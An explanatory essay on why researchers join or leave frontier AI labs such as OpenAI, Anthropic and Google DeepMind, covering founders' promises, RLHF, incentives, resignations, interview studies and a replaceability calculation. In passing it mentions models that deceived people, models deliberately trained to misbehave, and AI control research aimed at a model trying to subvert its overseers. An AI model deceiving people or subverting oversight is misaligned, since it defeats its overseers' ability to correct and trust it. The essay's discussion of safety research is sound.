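# Why researchers work at frontier AI labs, and how outsiders judge the labs' power

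## The labs, their researchers and the people who watch them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. People who work at these companies often say they are there to make a dangerous technology safe. Many outsiders see a small group gathering money, influence and control. Both descriptions can be true, which is partly why the argument is so hard to settle. The argument began before the present boom. The founders of the three best-known labs said early on what they were building and why, and people still judge the companies by those statements.

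### What the founders promised

Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy who became a video game developer and then a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. His business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. Investors were confused, "but we really meant it", Hassabis recalled in a conversation at Stanford (McDowell, 2026). The plan meant building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human being, and applying it mainly to science and medicine.

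When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis secured a pledge that nobody would put its AI to military use. The pledge has since lapsed. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, told him that Google now sells the technology to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, and asked whether he had compromised for the chance to reach his life's goal. Hassabis said he had not, because the world had become more dangerous, similar technology was widely available, and he still required benefits to substantially outweigh harms. Google merged DeepMind with its other AI lab, Google Brain, in April 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of both, Time reported.

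In its announcement of 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) promised to be a nonprofit with no need for financial return, which would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, encourage its researchers to publish, and share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Musk, Sam Altman and Peter Thiel, committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The founders also wanted AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the copy of the announcement that Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words, but the sentence on OpenAI's website now lacks "safely".

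OpenAI made a fuller set of commitments in its 2018 Charter. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It said its primary duty was to humanity, and promised to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate power and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees. It also feared a late race that left no time for precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a project was safety-conscious enough to qualify. Yet it also said that it must be on the cutting edge of capabilities, because policy and safety advocacy alone would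 not be enough.

OpenAI has since reworded its purpose repeatedly. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, linked the loss of the word "safely" to the company's restructuring as a for-profit. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version was cut to a single sentence that didn't mention safety. In April 2026 the chief executive published five new principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He promised to resist the consolidation of power and said that AI labs alone should not make the key decisions about AI. He did not repeat the commitment to stop and assist a rival, although he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. The Decoder pointed out that under the last principle, adaptability, the company explicitly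 reserves the right to change course. None of this is strong evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because a company's safety work can change or stay the same whatever its mission statement says.

Dario Amodei, who had overseen research at OpenAI, left with six colleagues, including his sister Daniela, and started Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a different approach to developing safer AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. In May of that year Anthropic (2021) announced a first large investment of $124 million and called itself an AI safety and research company. Amodei said the goal was research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them in a way that benefits people, so capability was part of the plan from the beginning. The team's earlier work had also combined capability and safety.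 It included GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, as well as papers on safety problems and on learning from human preferences. The announcement contains nothing on who should hold power over the technology, a subject OpenAI had at least addressed in its Charter.

### One project, two descriptions

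Capabilities research makes models able to do more. Safety research tries to keep them from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or because a model acts against its developers' intentions. Jack Clark made a similar distinction when he testified before Congress for OpenAI in April 2018. He said that much of the company's research pushed the frontiers of capability in specific areas, and one of his examples was a system that could out-compete human champions at the strategy game Dota 2. He described AI safety as the study of how to keep increasingly powerful systems predictable and interpretable (Clark, 2018).

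The line is clear in theory, but much actual work falls on both sides of it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard example. After its first training, on enormous quantities of text, a language model is good at continuing text but poor at doing what a user asks. Developers therefore have people judge the model's answers, typically by choosing the better of two. They use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate any given answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher ratings.

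According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the safety rationale is that if raters consistently reward harmless behaviour, training shifts the model towards safer outputs. The same training makes an erratic model follow instructions, which makes it something people will pay for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness as delicate, because too much pressure towards harmlessness produces a model that refuses reasonable requests, and too much towards helpfulness can produce one that gives away dangerous detail.

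Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI, at first under Amodei, and has faced the charge that he did more for capabilities than for safety. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defends the work he did between 2017 and 2020. He argued that researchers can hardly make progress on the harder problems of alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) until somebody has put the basic solutions into practice, and that other people would have developed RLHF sooner or later. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

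A critic who replied beneath the post thought the harm was far greater. The critic argued that human feedback was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT alone did as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that the conversational format and the ease of public access mattered much more. Neither of them measured the effect. Their estimates are so far apart because they disagree about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and knowing exactly how RLHF works does not settle that disagreement.

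Other safety research raises the same concern as RLHF. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research forecasting what future models will be able to do could enable dual-use capabilities, useful for good or harm, that offset its safety benefits. Although OpenAI concedes that safety progress must grow relative to capability progress, it has written that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. If so, safety researchers have a reason to want the next model built. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to want it later: when competition doubles the pace, safety researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models before a successor replaces it.

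### Motive and incentive

If the work does not reveal which side a researcher is on, it is natural to look at what the researcher gets out of it, but this requires distinguishing motives from incentives. A motive is the reason a person acts, as far as anyone can know it. An incentive is a reward or penalty attached to an action, whether or not the person acts because of it. Outsiders can often see incentives in job offers and share prices, but they have to infer motives.

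Hassabis and his colleagues took no salary in DeepMind's early days, and he sold the company to Google although, as Fortune reported, Meta had offered more. He says that if the company had failed, he would have worked on AI in a university or wherever he could. Money doesn't explain these choices well, but pay is only one kind of incentive. Building AGI takes computing power that only a few technology giants have, and Perrigo observed that this gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. Someone who cares little about salary may still hesitate to oppose the company that owns the computers they need.

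Employees' motives are less clear. OpenAI's leaders were open about using money to recruit. When OpenAI created a company with capped returns for investors and staff, one stated purpose was to attract employees with "startup-like equity", meaning part-ownership that gains value as the business does. At Anthropic, many staff reportedly turned down offers from Meta worth tens of millions of dollars, and Amodei reportedly now worries that some newer recruits come for the money. Eastern Eye's *Why Dario Amodei went from leaving OpenAI over principles* relays both reports second-hand. Even if they are accurate, staff who stay at a company whose valuation is soaring don't sacrifice much financially, so the refusals are weaker evidence of idealism than they first appear. They still count against the theory that researchers simply go wherever they are paid most.

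A well-paid researcher, then, may be working for some other reason. But pay may also influence a researcher who is entirely sincere. For example, someone who joined a lab to prevent a catastrophe, and who owns shares in it, might have to judge from mixed evidence whether a new model is safe enough to release. The answer that protects the value of her shares also keeps her colleagues happy and lets her continue work she believes in. She could reach it without lying to anyone, through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one would like to be true, usually without noticing.

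### Sincerity, judgement and legitimacy

Much confusion about the labs comes from treating three separate questions as one. The first is whether the people there believe what they say. The second is whether their judgement is sound, both about the dangers and about their own ability to manage them. The third is whether their power is legitimate, that is, whether they should be the ones making these decisions.

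In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, posted in his support. Hubinger wrote that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought the company was trying its best, but said that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to find one. Coxon and Hubinger share this fear but made different choices about staying at Anthropic, and their sincerity can't show which of them chose well.

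Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating the risks of AI to help Anthropic's reputation and business, and others call its approach safety theatre. He told CBS News that his concerns are genuine. He also replied that people can verify some of the company's claims now, while others depend on the future. That second reply is a good answer to someone who thinks he is mistaken, but it doesn't address his motives. Accuracy and sincerity are easily confused, though neither establishes the other, since a person can exaggerate for gain and still turn out to be right.

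Amodei has been blunter about legitimacy. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). A few months later, Fortune (2026) quoted him as at least somewhat uncomfortable with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident". His candour suggests that he is sincere, but admitting that he lacks a right to decide does not give him one. An election would not cure bad judgement either, since an official with full legal authority can misread the technology as badly as anyone. Evidence about legitimacy has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the companies' ownership and boards, which determine who can overrule or remove the people in charge.

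### The outside observers

An outside observer is anyone who judges the labs without working for them. Former employees such as Coxon count as insiders here because they know the companies from within. Observers worry about quite different things.

Academics who study industry power ask who owns the computing power, the data and the routes to customers, and what those owners can do to everyone else. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has raised a similar concern, which Perrigo put to Hassabis. She objects that an AI assistant that helps with everything needs access to almost everything in its user's life, and that Google makes its money from advertising. Her objection would apply even if AI never became more capable than it is today.

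Safety advocates who oppose the labs usually accept much of what insiders say about extreme danger and conclude that the companies should slow down or stop. Some were once friendlier to the labs. In 2015, Conn reproduced OpenAI's launch announcement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In 2023, the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

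Journalists do much of the work of checking whether the labs do what they say, as with the mission statements and the military pledge, but they depend on interviews and documents that the labs can withhold. Only officials can compel the labs, and they are divided over whether to do so. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". In the same week, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, complained that technology companies say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

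The public has the least information and a large stake, whatever it thinks of the talk of extinction. Amodei himself has said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

These people disagree with one another at least as much as they disagree with insiders. A campaigner for a pause and a sceptic who thinks the dangers are marketing both criticise Anthropic but have almost nothing else in common. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that same September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". On that point he is much closer to the campaigner than to the Treasury Secretary.

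## What researchers say about why they work at the labs

Researchers at frontier labs give about six reasons for working there. They find the problems interesting, want to make the technology less dangerous from inside, and hope for cures and economic growth. They also want to be where the important work happens, value the money, and believe that somebody will build the technology whether or not they help. People who explain themselves at any length usually give several of these reasons. The belief that AI is coming anyway removes an objection to taking the job but, unlike the other reasons, doesn't make anyone want it.

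### The reasons they give

Jacob Coxon trained models at OpenAI from 2023 and then at Anthropic, until he resigned in September 2026. He has said that the job at first felt much like any other mathematical research. He knew the industry was important, but he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to other people. New York Magazine published interviews with him and seven other former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 5 October 2026. This account of the interviews relies on Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article that names five of the eight and translates some of their answers, so their exact wording is uncertain.

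Coxon's early attitude involved little ideology. Someone can do frontier research for the same reasons people do mathematics, and ask only later what it is for. Hassabis has said he would have worked on AI in a university if DeepMind had failed, which suggests a similar motivation.

Other people join because of the danger. A philosopher who left a grantmaking foundation for Anthropic in late 2025, to help design the character of its model Claude, gave an unusually full account of his reasons. He thought working there might be his best way to help the arrival of advanced AI go well, though he wasn't confident. He agreed with much of what critics say about the labs. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he believed that Anthropic itself could play an important part in such a catastrophe and that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone.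 He still joined, because he judged that the company probably does more good than harm, and he thought his own work there could be worth doing even if that judgement was wrong.

Some of OpenAI's safety staff have been as blunt. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in the newsletter thezvi, collected posts that they wrote before losing their jobs in the autumn of 2026. Mikita Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and urged the industry to avoid building models that reason in a form people can't read. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy to be allowed to say so. Both saw a serious danger in what their employer was building and worked on reducing it, though neither was explaining why he had taken the job. Coxon has claimed that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", according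 to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). He may be right about many of them, but plainly not all.

Lab leaders express the hope for medical or economic benefit most clearly. Hassabis wanted from the beginning to apply AGI to science and medicine. Amodei promises a world without poverty or disease, and Musk speaks of "universal high income", as NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* noted. Jeff Wu, who spent six years at OpenAI, told New York Magazine that the company emphasised AI's enormous benefits and therefore felt some need to play down the most extreme risks.

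However, an executive's vision is weak evidence of what a lower-ranking engineer cares about. Of the five people Huxiu names, Pamela Mishkin comes closest to an economic motive, and she doesn't talk about abundance. She led OpenAI's economic research, where she wanted to ease what she expects to be a hard and painful transition for workers. She thought safety discussions focused on either present harms such as bias or the distant prospect of extinction, and neglected the economic shock in between.

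Being close to the work also appeals to some researchers in itself. The philosopher had written about frontier AI from a distance for years, and he wanted to see how the companies make it and whether his ideas would hold up. Coxon said that staying at a lab was partly a way of coping with powerlessness, because people who can watch the next model being trained feel involved and therefore a little safer. That feeling can keep them in the job whether or not they have any influence over the model.

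Researchers are less open about money, but the philosopher said he accepted shares in Anthropic knowing that they gave him a financial interest in the company's success. He thought about giving away some of the proceeds, but he also considered his own security, his family and the freedom to choose his later work. He did not claim that his reasons were all altruistic.

The belief that AI is coming anyway takes several forms. Christiano used a modest version when he argued that others would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Coxon thinks his former colleagues at Anthropic hold a stronger version, that they must build the technology themselves despite the risk because nobody else will act responsibly. Wu recalled a harsher story, in which Anthropic's competitors were evil and neither OpenAI nor China could be trusted. NDTV's commentator thought the race might be the most important reason.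 All of them except Christiano are describing what other people believe. Coxon and Wu know Anthropic well, but they are also explaining why they rejected its reasoning, so they probably don't give the strongest version of it.

At least one motive falls outside the usual six. Introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, Qureshi quotes her description of a man who worried more about humans staying in charge than about humans losing control. He thought superintelligent AIs deserved the future more than people did. Sun has spent a lot of time at AI parties and conferences in Silicon Valley, and interviews people there off the record. She doesn't think the view is common inside the labs, but she thinks it makes progress on safety and policy harder.

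### How lab staff talk about the danger

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at a frontier lab and four had done so before. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

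The team found seven participants by searching for papers on the subject, eight through conference workshops, and the remaining ten through professional contacts and earlier participants' recommendations. Participants were anonymous by default and could review their quotations before publication. Field alone read the transcripts for recurring themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones. The team used Claude to classify the transcripts for the charts of participants' positions. This is a little awkward because Claude is an Anthropic product and Anthropic's staff were among the participants, although deciding whether someone favours a policy is a fairly simple task.

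Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would make every other danger worse, and 17 that it would advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Six brought up the concentration of power, and only three brought up commercial pressure to use the new capabilities quickly at the expense of safety. These numbers count only the people who mentioned a concern, so the other 22 may well share the worry about commercial pressure. Still, it is striking that a group including 11 current or former lab employees talked so much more about the technology than about the incentives of the companies making it.

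All the participants who worked at frontier labs had thought about these scenarios, and they said the subject came up regularly at work. One said that leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. The academics described a different atmosphere. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a lab, not an academic, claimed that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding.

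Participants gave two explanations for why lab researchers were more alarmed. A former lab researcher credited experience, saying that people inside the labs had watched AI improve for years and had seen one confident objection after another turn out to be false. Others pointed to selection, because "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs. The interviews can't separate these explanations, because Field and colleagues spoke to each person only once. That would require interviewing the same researchers before they joined a lab and again some years later. The lab researchers also disagreed among themselves. One rejected the idea of a sudden explosion and expected gradual change that people could observe as it happened.

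The interviewers first asked each person what had brought them to their research and what motivated them, but the paper doesn't report the answers. It is therefore much better evidence of what lab staff fear than of why they work at the labs. It also doesn't link individuals to companies, so readers can't use it to compare Meta and Google DeepMind, which were both represented, with Anthropic.

Private messages help show whether the fear is sincere. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report from September 2026, quotes Anthropic's internal chat after Coxon resigned. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. "It's just public-facing now." A dozen employees at several companies described similar conversations among researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google, in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private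 dinners. People writing to colleagues have less reason to perform for investors or regulators than people posting in public, so these messages are stronger evidence than another open letter would be, and they make it hard to believe that the talk of catastrophe is only a public pose. But sincere fear of the technology doesn't explain why the people who feel it keep working at the labs.

### What changed for those who left

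The eight people in New York Magazine's article left in different years and for different reasons. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study unemployment better outside a company. In Huxiu's interpretation, they had always known AI was risky, some had joined for that reason, and they later lost trust in the labs and their leaders. This fits some of them better than others. Coxon says he at first left the big questions to other people, so he seems to have come to fear AI as well as losing trust in the labs.

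Coxon said the change began with the plans for the next models. Researchers still had to supply the ideas and closely monitor the system, but he thought a coming generation of models might propose equally good ideas and then run the research itself. He made up his mind after a conversation with Anthropic's head of research about the following year. As he remembers it, some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and had even less hope of international cooperation. He had assumed that all of society would be taking superintelligence seriously by the time it was near, but he found that a company was planning to go ahead without that.

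Wu took longer to become disappointed. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI that is smarter than people following human intentions. He moved to Anthropic in 2024 and later left. OpenAI had talked mostly about AI's benefits and Anthropic mostly about its dangers, but both concluded that they should build more powerful AI, so a researcher who changes labs in search of better reasons may be disappointed.

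Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 and had talked with people at Anthropic since its founding. He kept hearing one justification, that the company should first accumulate power and credibility and then use them to do good, such as by promoting sensible regulation. He calls this a moral debt. The company takes risks with the technology now and promises to make up for them with good conduct later, but as long as its rivals keep advancing, it always has a reason to delay. Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from inside, but found that its leaders listened carefully, agreed, and then did nothing.

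That is a serious charge, and it comes from one side only. A leader who considers a proposal and rejects it can look much the same to the person who made it. Kokotajlo's description of the reasoning is easier to check, because OpenAI's Charter makes the same case for staying at the cutting edge.

Researchers who leave a lab haven't always changed their motives. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, left in 2024 and later founded AVERI, an organisation that aims to audit AI companies independently. He argues that the companies shouldn't be allowed to assess themselves. He still wants the labs to behave more safely, but now thinks he can do more to bring that about from outside. His departure is therefore not evidence that he was insincere when he joined, or that the colleagues who stayed are insincere.

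### Impact and prestige

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that people's idea of impact is tied to closeness to wealth and prestige. He based this partly on his own time at the two companies. If he is right, a researcher who says "I can do the most good here" may be sincere but biased toward rich and prestigious employers. Suppose she is choosing between a frontier lab and a small university research group. The lab's famous colleagues, enormous computing resources and attention from governments would give her real influence, but they also make the job impressive, and she may be unable to tell whether the influence or the prestige is persuading her.

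Remarks by other insiders give the suggestion some support. One Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company said publicly that their value had almost no effect on the advice he gives there. But he admitted to other pressures, including his social circle, a secure and high-status job, and the appeal of being among the people in the know. Kokotajlo remembers a researcher telling him, in effect, that he was nobody now that he had left, and asking who would protect him. Those words are about losing one's place in the world and have little to do with how best to prevent a catastrophe.

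Coxon's memories of Anthropic are only weak evidence against Ngo. Coxon said staff there called themselves ants and would quickly move to lower-status jobs that interested them less if the company's mission required it. People who cared mainly about rank would presumably resist, but an employee who takes a humbler post at Anthropic keeps most of the standing that comes with working there. A harder test would be whether researchers turn down the labs for obscure places where they expect to achieve more. Brundage and Kokotajlo gave up jobs at OpenAI, but two well-known cases can't show how common that is. Ngo's own experience can't either, since it covers only two companies and he was looking back on both.

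### Who agrees to talk

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. Some of the others were doubtless just busy, but people who find self-improving AI a silly idea also had little reason to spend an hour discussing it. The team recruited partly through contacts from a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety, though they deliberately looked for contrarians and don't claim that their sample is representative. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, drew on an even narrower pool. Its author chose people partly because they were easy to track down, and everyone he approached already believed to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

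The same bias affects public statements. Jasmine Wang, one of the safety researchers who left OpenAI with Balesni and Korbak, said that she and 1,385 other people had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. If she is roughly right, about nine in ten did not sign. They may have disagreed, been afraid, or never given it much thought. An engineer at Meta who enjoys the work, likes the salary and doesn't expect the world to end has little reason to write about it, and there may be many people like that.

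Current employees also have to consider what they can safely say. The philosopher settled this with Anthropic before he started. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Korbak's post suggests that OpenAI, too, tolerated open criticism. Then, in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired him, Balesni and Wang, saying that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three called this a pretext and said that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. They also warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues. Even if OpenAI's account is true, colleagues who suspect that the three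 were fired for their criticism have reason to keep quiet.

Former employees can speak more freely, though not always completely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company said he could keep the shares he had already earned only if he promised not to disparage it. He refused, and eventually kept the shares anyway. Others in his position may have signed.

Leaving also changes how people remember their time at a lab. Someone who has resigned in protest may come to see early doubts that seemed minor at the time as the first steps toward resigning. Someone who has stayed has a similar reason to remember reassuring evidence. Resignation stories now have a standard form. When David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, announced his resignation in October 2026, he called it "something of a cliché", as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported. His complaints about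 haste and overconfidence may still be true, but later accounts that follow the form are not fully independent of earlier ones.

Statements people make before they join are more useful for this reason. The philosopher wrote down his doubts about Anthropic while he was between jobs, and said that being unable to write publicly as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. In a few years anyone will be able to compare what he does with what he said, because he left a kind of record that almost nobody else has.

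An anonymous survey could reach some of the people who never speak in public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has designed one with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and the survey includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. In early June 2026 AIWI was still collecting responses and promised to publish a report. The survey's questions cover which concerns employees could raise, what stops them, and how their companies handle the concerns they do raise, but not why employees took the job. AIWI has said it will not compare or rank the companies.

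## The argument for doing safety research inside a lab

Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone needs a reason to join a company that builds it. Researchers who join for the sake of safety usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Frontier labs will build the most dangerous models.
2. Safety research needs access to those models.
3. A lab is more likely to use findings that its own staff make.
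4. A safety-minded person does more good in the job than whoever would otherwise fill it.
5. The harm of helping the company is smaller than these gains.

The argument is about one person's job, so it can hold even if the company does more harm than good. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic despite his doubts, thinks safety researchers he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm. The argument is therefore more modest than the claim that a careful company must stay ahead of careless ones.

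### Access to the most dangerous models

Hardly anyone disputes that the labs will build the most dangerous models if nobody stops them. In June 2025 a critic who tells software engineers never to take lab jobs challenged the assumption that nobody will. This critic thinks that dismissing the possibility of a global halt is self-defeating, since many policymakers are privately worried and most Americans favour regulating AI.

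Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But he argues that a pause mainly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that work, and that labs can help bring about restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger. Ben Todd, who cofounded the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, takes a similar view in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He wants some people to build support for a temporary pause and others to prepare for a world without one. He thinks people disagree largely because they differ on how likely catastrophe is. If alignment research has no real hope of working, an indefinite pause is the only thing worth pursuing, and a lab job is at best a distraction from it.

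Some safety research needs a lab's models. Researchers can't test how much an unreleased model would help a would-be bioterrorist unless they have access to it. New problems can also appear suddenly, as when a new generation of models sometimes deceived people, though earlier models had shown little sign of deception. Todd's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, thought aligning the best freely available model was quite different from aligning Anthropic's Mythos. He was less sure that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires a lab's models, because researchers understand so little about any model that they can still learn plenty from open ones.

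*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by someone about to join a lab's safety team, argues for the access a lab provides, but with heavy qualifications. Labs have the computing power for large experiments, including work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can test safety techniques on them. But most promising lines of safety research began outside the labs, which adopted them later. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, pioneered AI control, which seeks ways to get useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research can also say publicly that a lab released something dangerous, which is much harder for an employee to do.

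Access is therefore a good reason to join a lab only if a researcher has a project that needs it, rather than a general wish to work on safety. Todd asks people to have a concrete plan and to know why they couldn't carry it out elsewhere. Like Ngo, he thinks fame and pay can bias people towards joining a lab.

### Whether the lab uses what its researchers find

A safety technique only protects people once a developer applies it. An outside researcher has to hope that the right people at a lab will read the paper, believe it and find time to act on it. According to *Reasons for and against*, a researcher inside the lab has someone in their management line whose job is to convince those people. This advantage matters more if dangerous models are only a few years away, because outside ideas have less time to spread.

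Mrinank Sharma's work at Anthropic shows that safety research done inside a lab can reach its products. Sharma, who resigned in February 2026, led the company's safeguards research team and, as Landymore reported in Futurism, said he had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* adds that he helped put those safeguards into Anthropic's products. But this is a fairly easy case, since a company has its own reasons to keep its chatbot from helping terrorists. It would be much harder for a company to act on findings that would set it back months or stop a product launch, and Sharma's work doesn't show whether it would.

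The critic who always advises refusing lab jobs thinks the hard cases have already gone badly. To steer a lab, an employee would need to gain influence in an organisation committed to speed, avoid adopting its outlook, push against its financial interests, and survive the backlash. Many of OpenAI's safety staff, some of them very senior, left in spring 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders. *Reasons for and against* also says that changing a whole lab's priorities is probably far harder than new recruits imagine, although they may be able to change their own team's.

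80,000 Hours also now gives less weight to the chance to influence a lab from inside. In 2023 it counted the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance among the advantages of working there. The current version of its article *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), last substantially revised in August 2024, says that wanting to influence the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take the job.

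Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argues that safety researchers can be useful inside a company even if they can't steer it. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he imagines a careless developer with about ten employees who are seriously worried about misaligned AI. They have little money or political support, so whatever they propose must be cheap, use little computing power and cause their colleagues almost no inconvenience, or the company will undo it. They could still collect evidence of danger, add some direct safeguards and do alignment research. One reader of the essay guessed that such a group might get only 0.3% of the company's computing power but could still do useful work with it.

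This reply is sensible if the first few precautions are the most valuable, which Todd thinks is likely. Finding the ten people is harder. Todd says that employees who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years, and that people grow more like their colleagues. Another opponent of the idea, who had interviewed people and looked at historical cases, guessed that at most one in ten researchers would keep their original purpose long enough to act on it. The plan would be much less promising at one in ten than at eight in ten.

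### Who would do the job otherwise

People most often get the premise about replacements wrong, because it is easy to mistake a job's importance for the difference one person makes by taking it. Suppose a lab and a nonprofit both offer a researcher a job. At the lab, she would produce 100 units of safety benefit and the next candidate would produce 80, so her counterfactual impact would be 20. At the nonprofit, she would have fewer resources and produce only 60 units, but the next candidate would produce 30, so her impact would be 30 and she would do more good there. Together, the two jobs would produce 130 units if she joined the lab (100 + 30) and 140 if she joined the nonprofit (80 + 60).

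If the lab's next candidate would instead produce only 50 units, the researcher would add 50 at the lab and still 30 at the nonprofit, so she should choose the lab.

The lab job might also speed up capabilities, and the calculation needs a term for that. If S is the safety benefit a person produces and H is the harm that person does by speeding up AI, measured in the same units, then:

net impact = (S of the researcher − S of the replacement) − (H of the researcher − H of the replacement)

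Suppose she would do 40 units of harm at the lab and the weaker replacement would do 15. Her 25 units of extra harm cut her net impact at the lab from 50 to 25, which makes the nonprofit the better choice again. The lab is better only if her extra harm is below 20. Counting harm can also favour the lab. If the replacement cared little about safety and would do 40 units of harm to her 15, she would prevent 25 units by taking the job. For simplicity, the table leaves out any harm from the nonprofit job.

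| The lab's next candidate produces | Safety she adds at the lab | Extra harm she does at the lab | Net impact at the lab | Net impact at the nonprofit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Nonprofit |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 30 | Lab |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 30 | Nonprofit |
| 80 | 20 | −25 | 45 | 30 | Lab |

Nobody has real numbers to put in this table. *Reasons for and against* says that far more people want to join labs' safety teams than the teams can hire, but that it's unclear how much worse the next candidate would be. 80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be given much weight. It adds that getting the offer is some evidence of being better than the next person, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. If they are, taking the job may give the lab one more researcher. The replacement's figures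 then drop to zero, and she is responsible for all 100 units of benefit and all of the harm.

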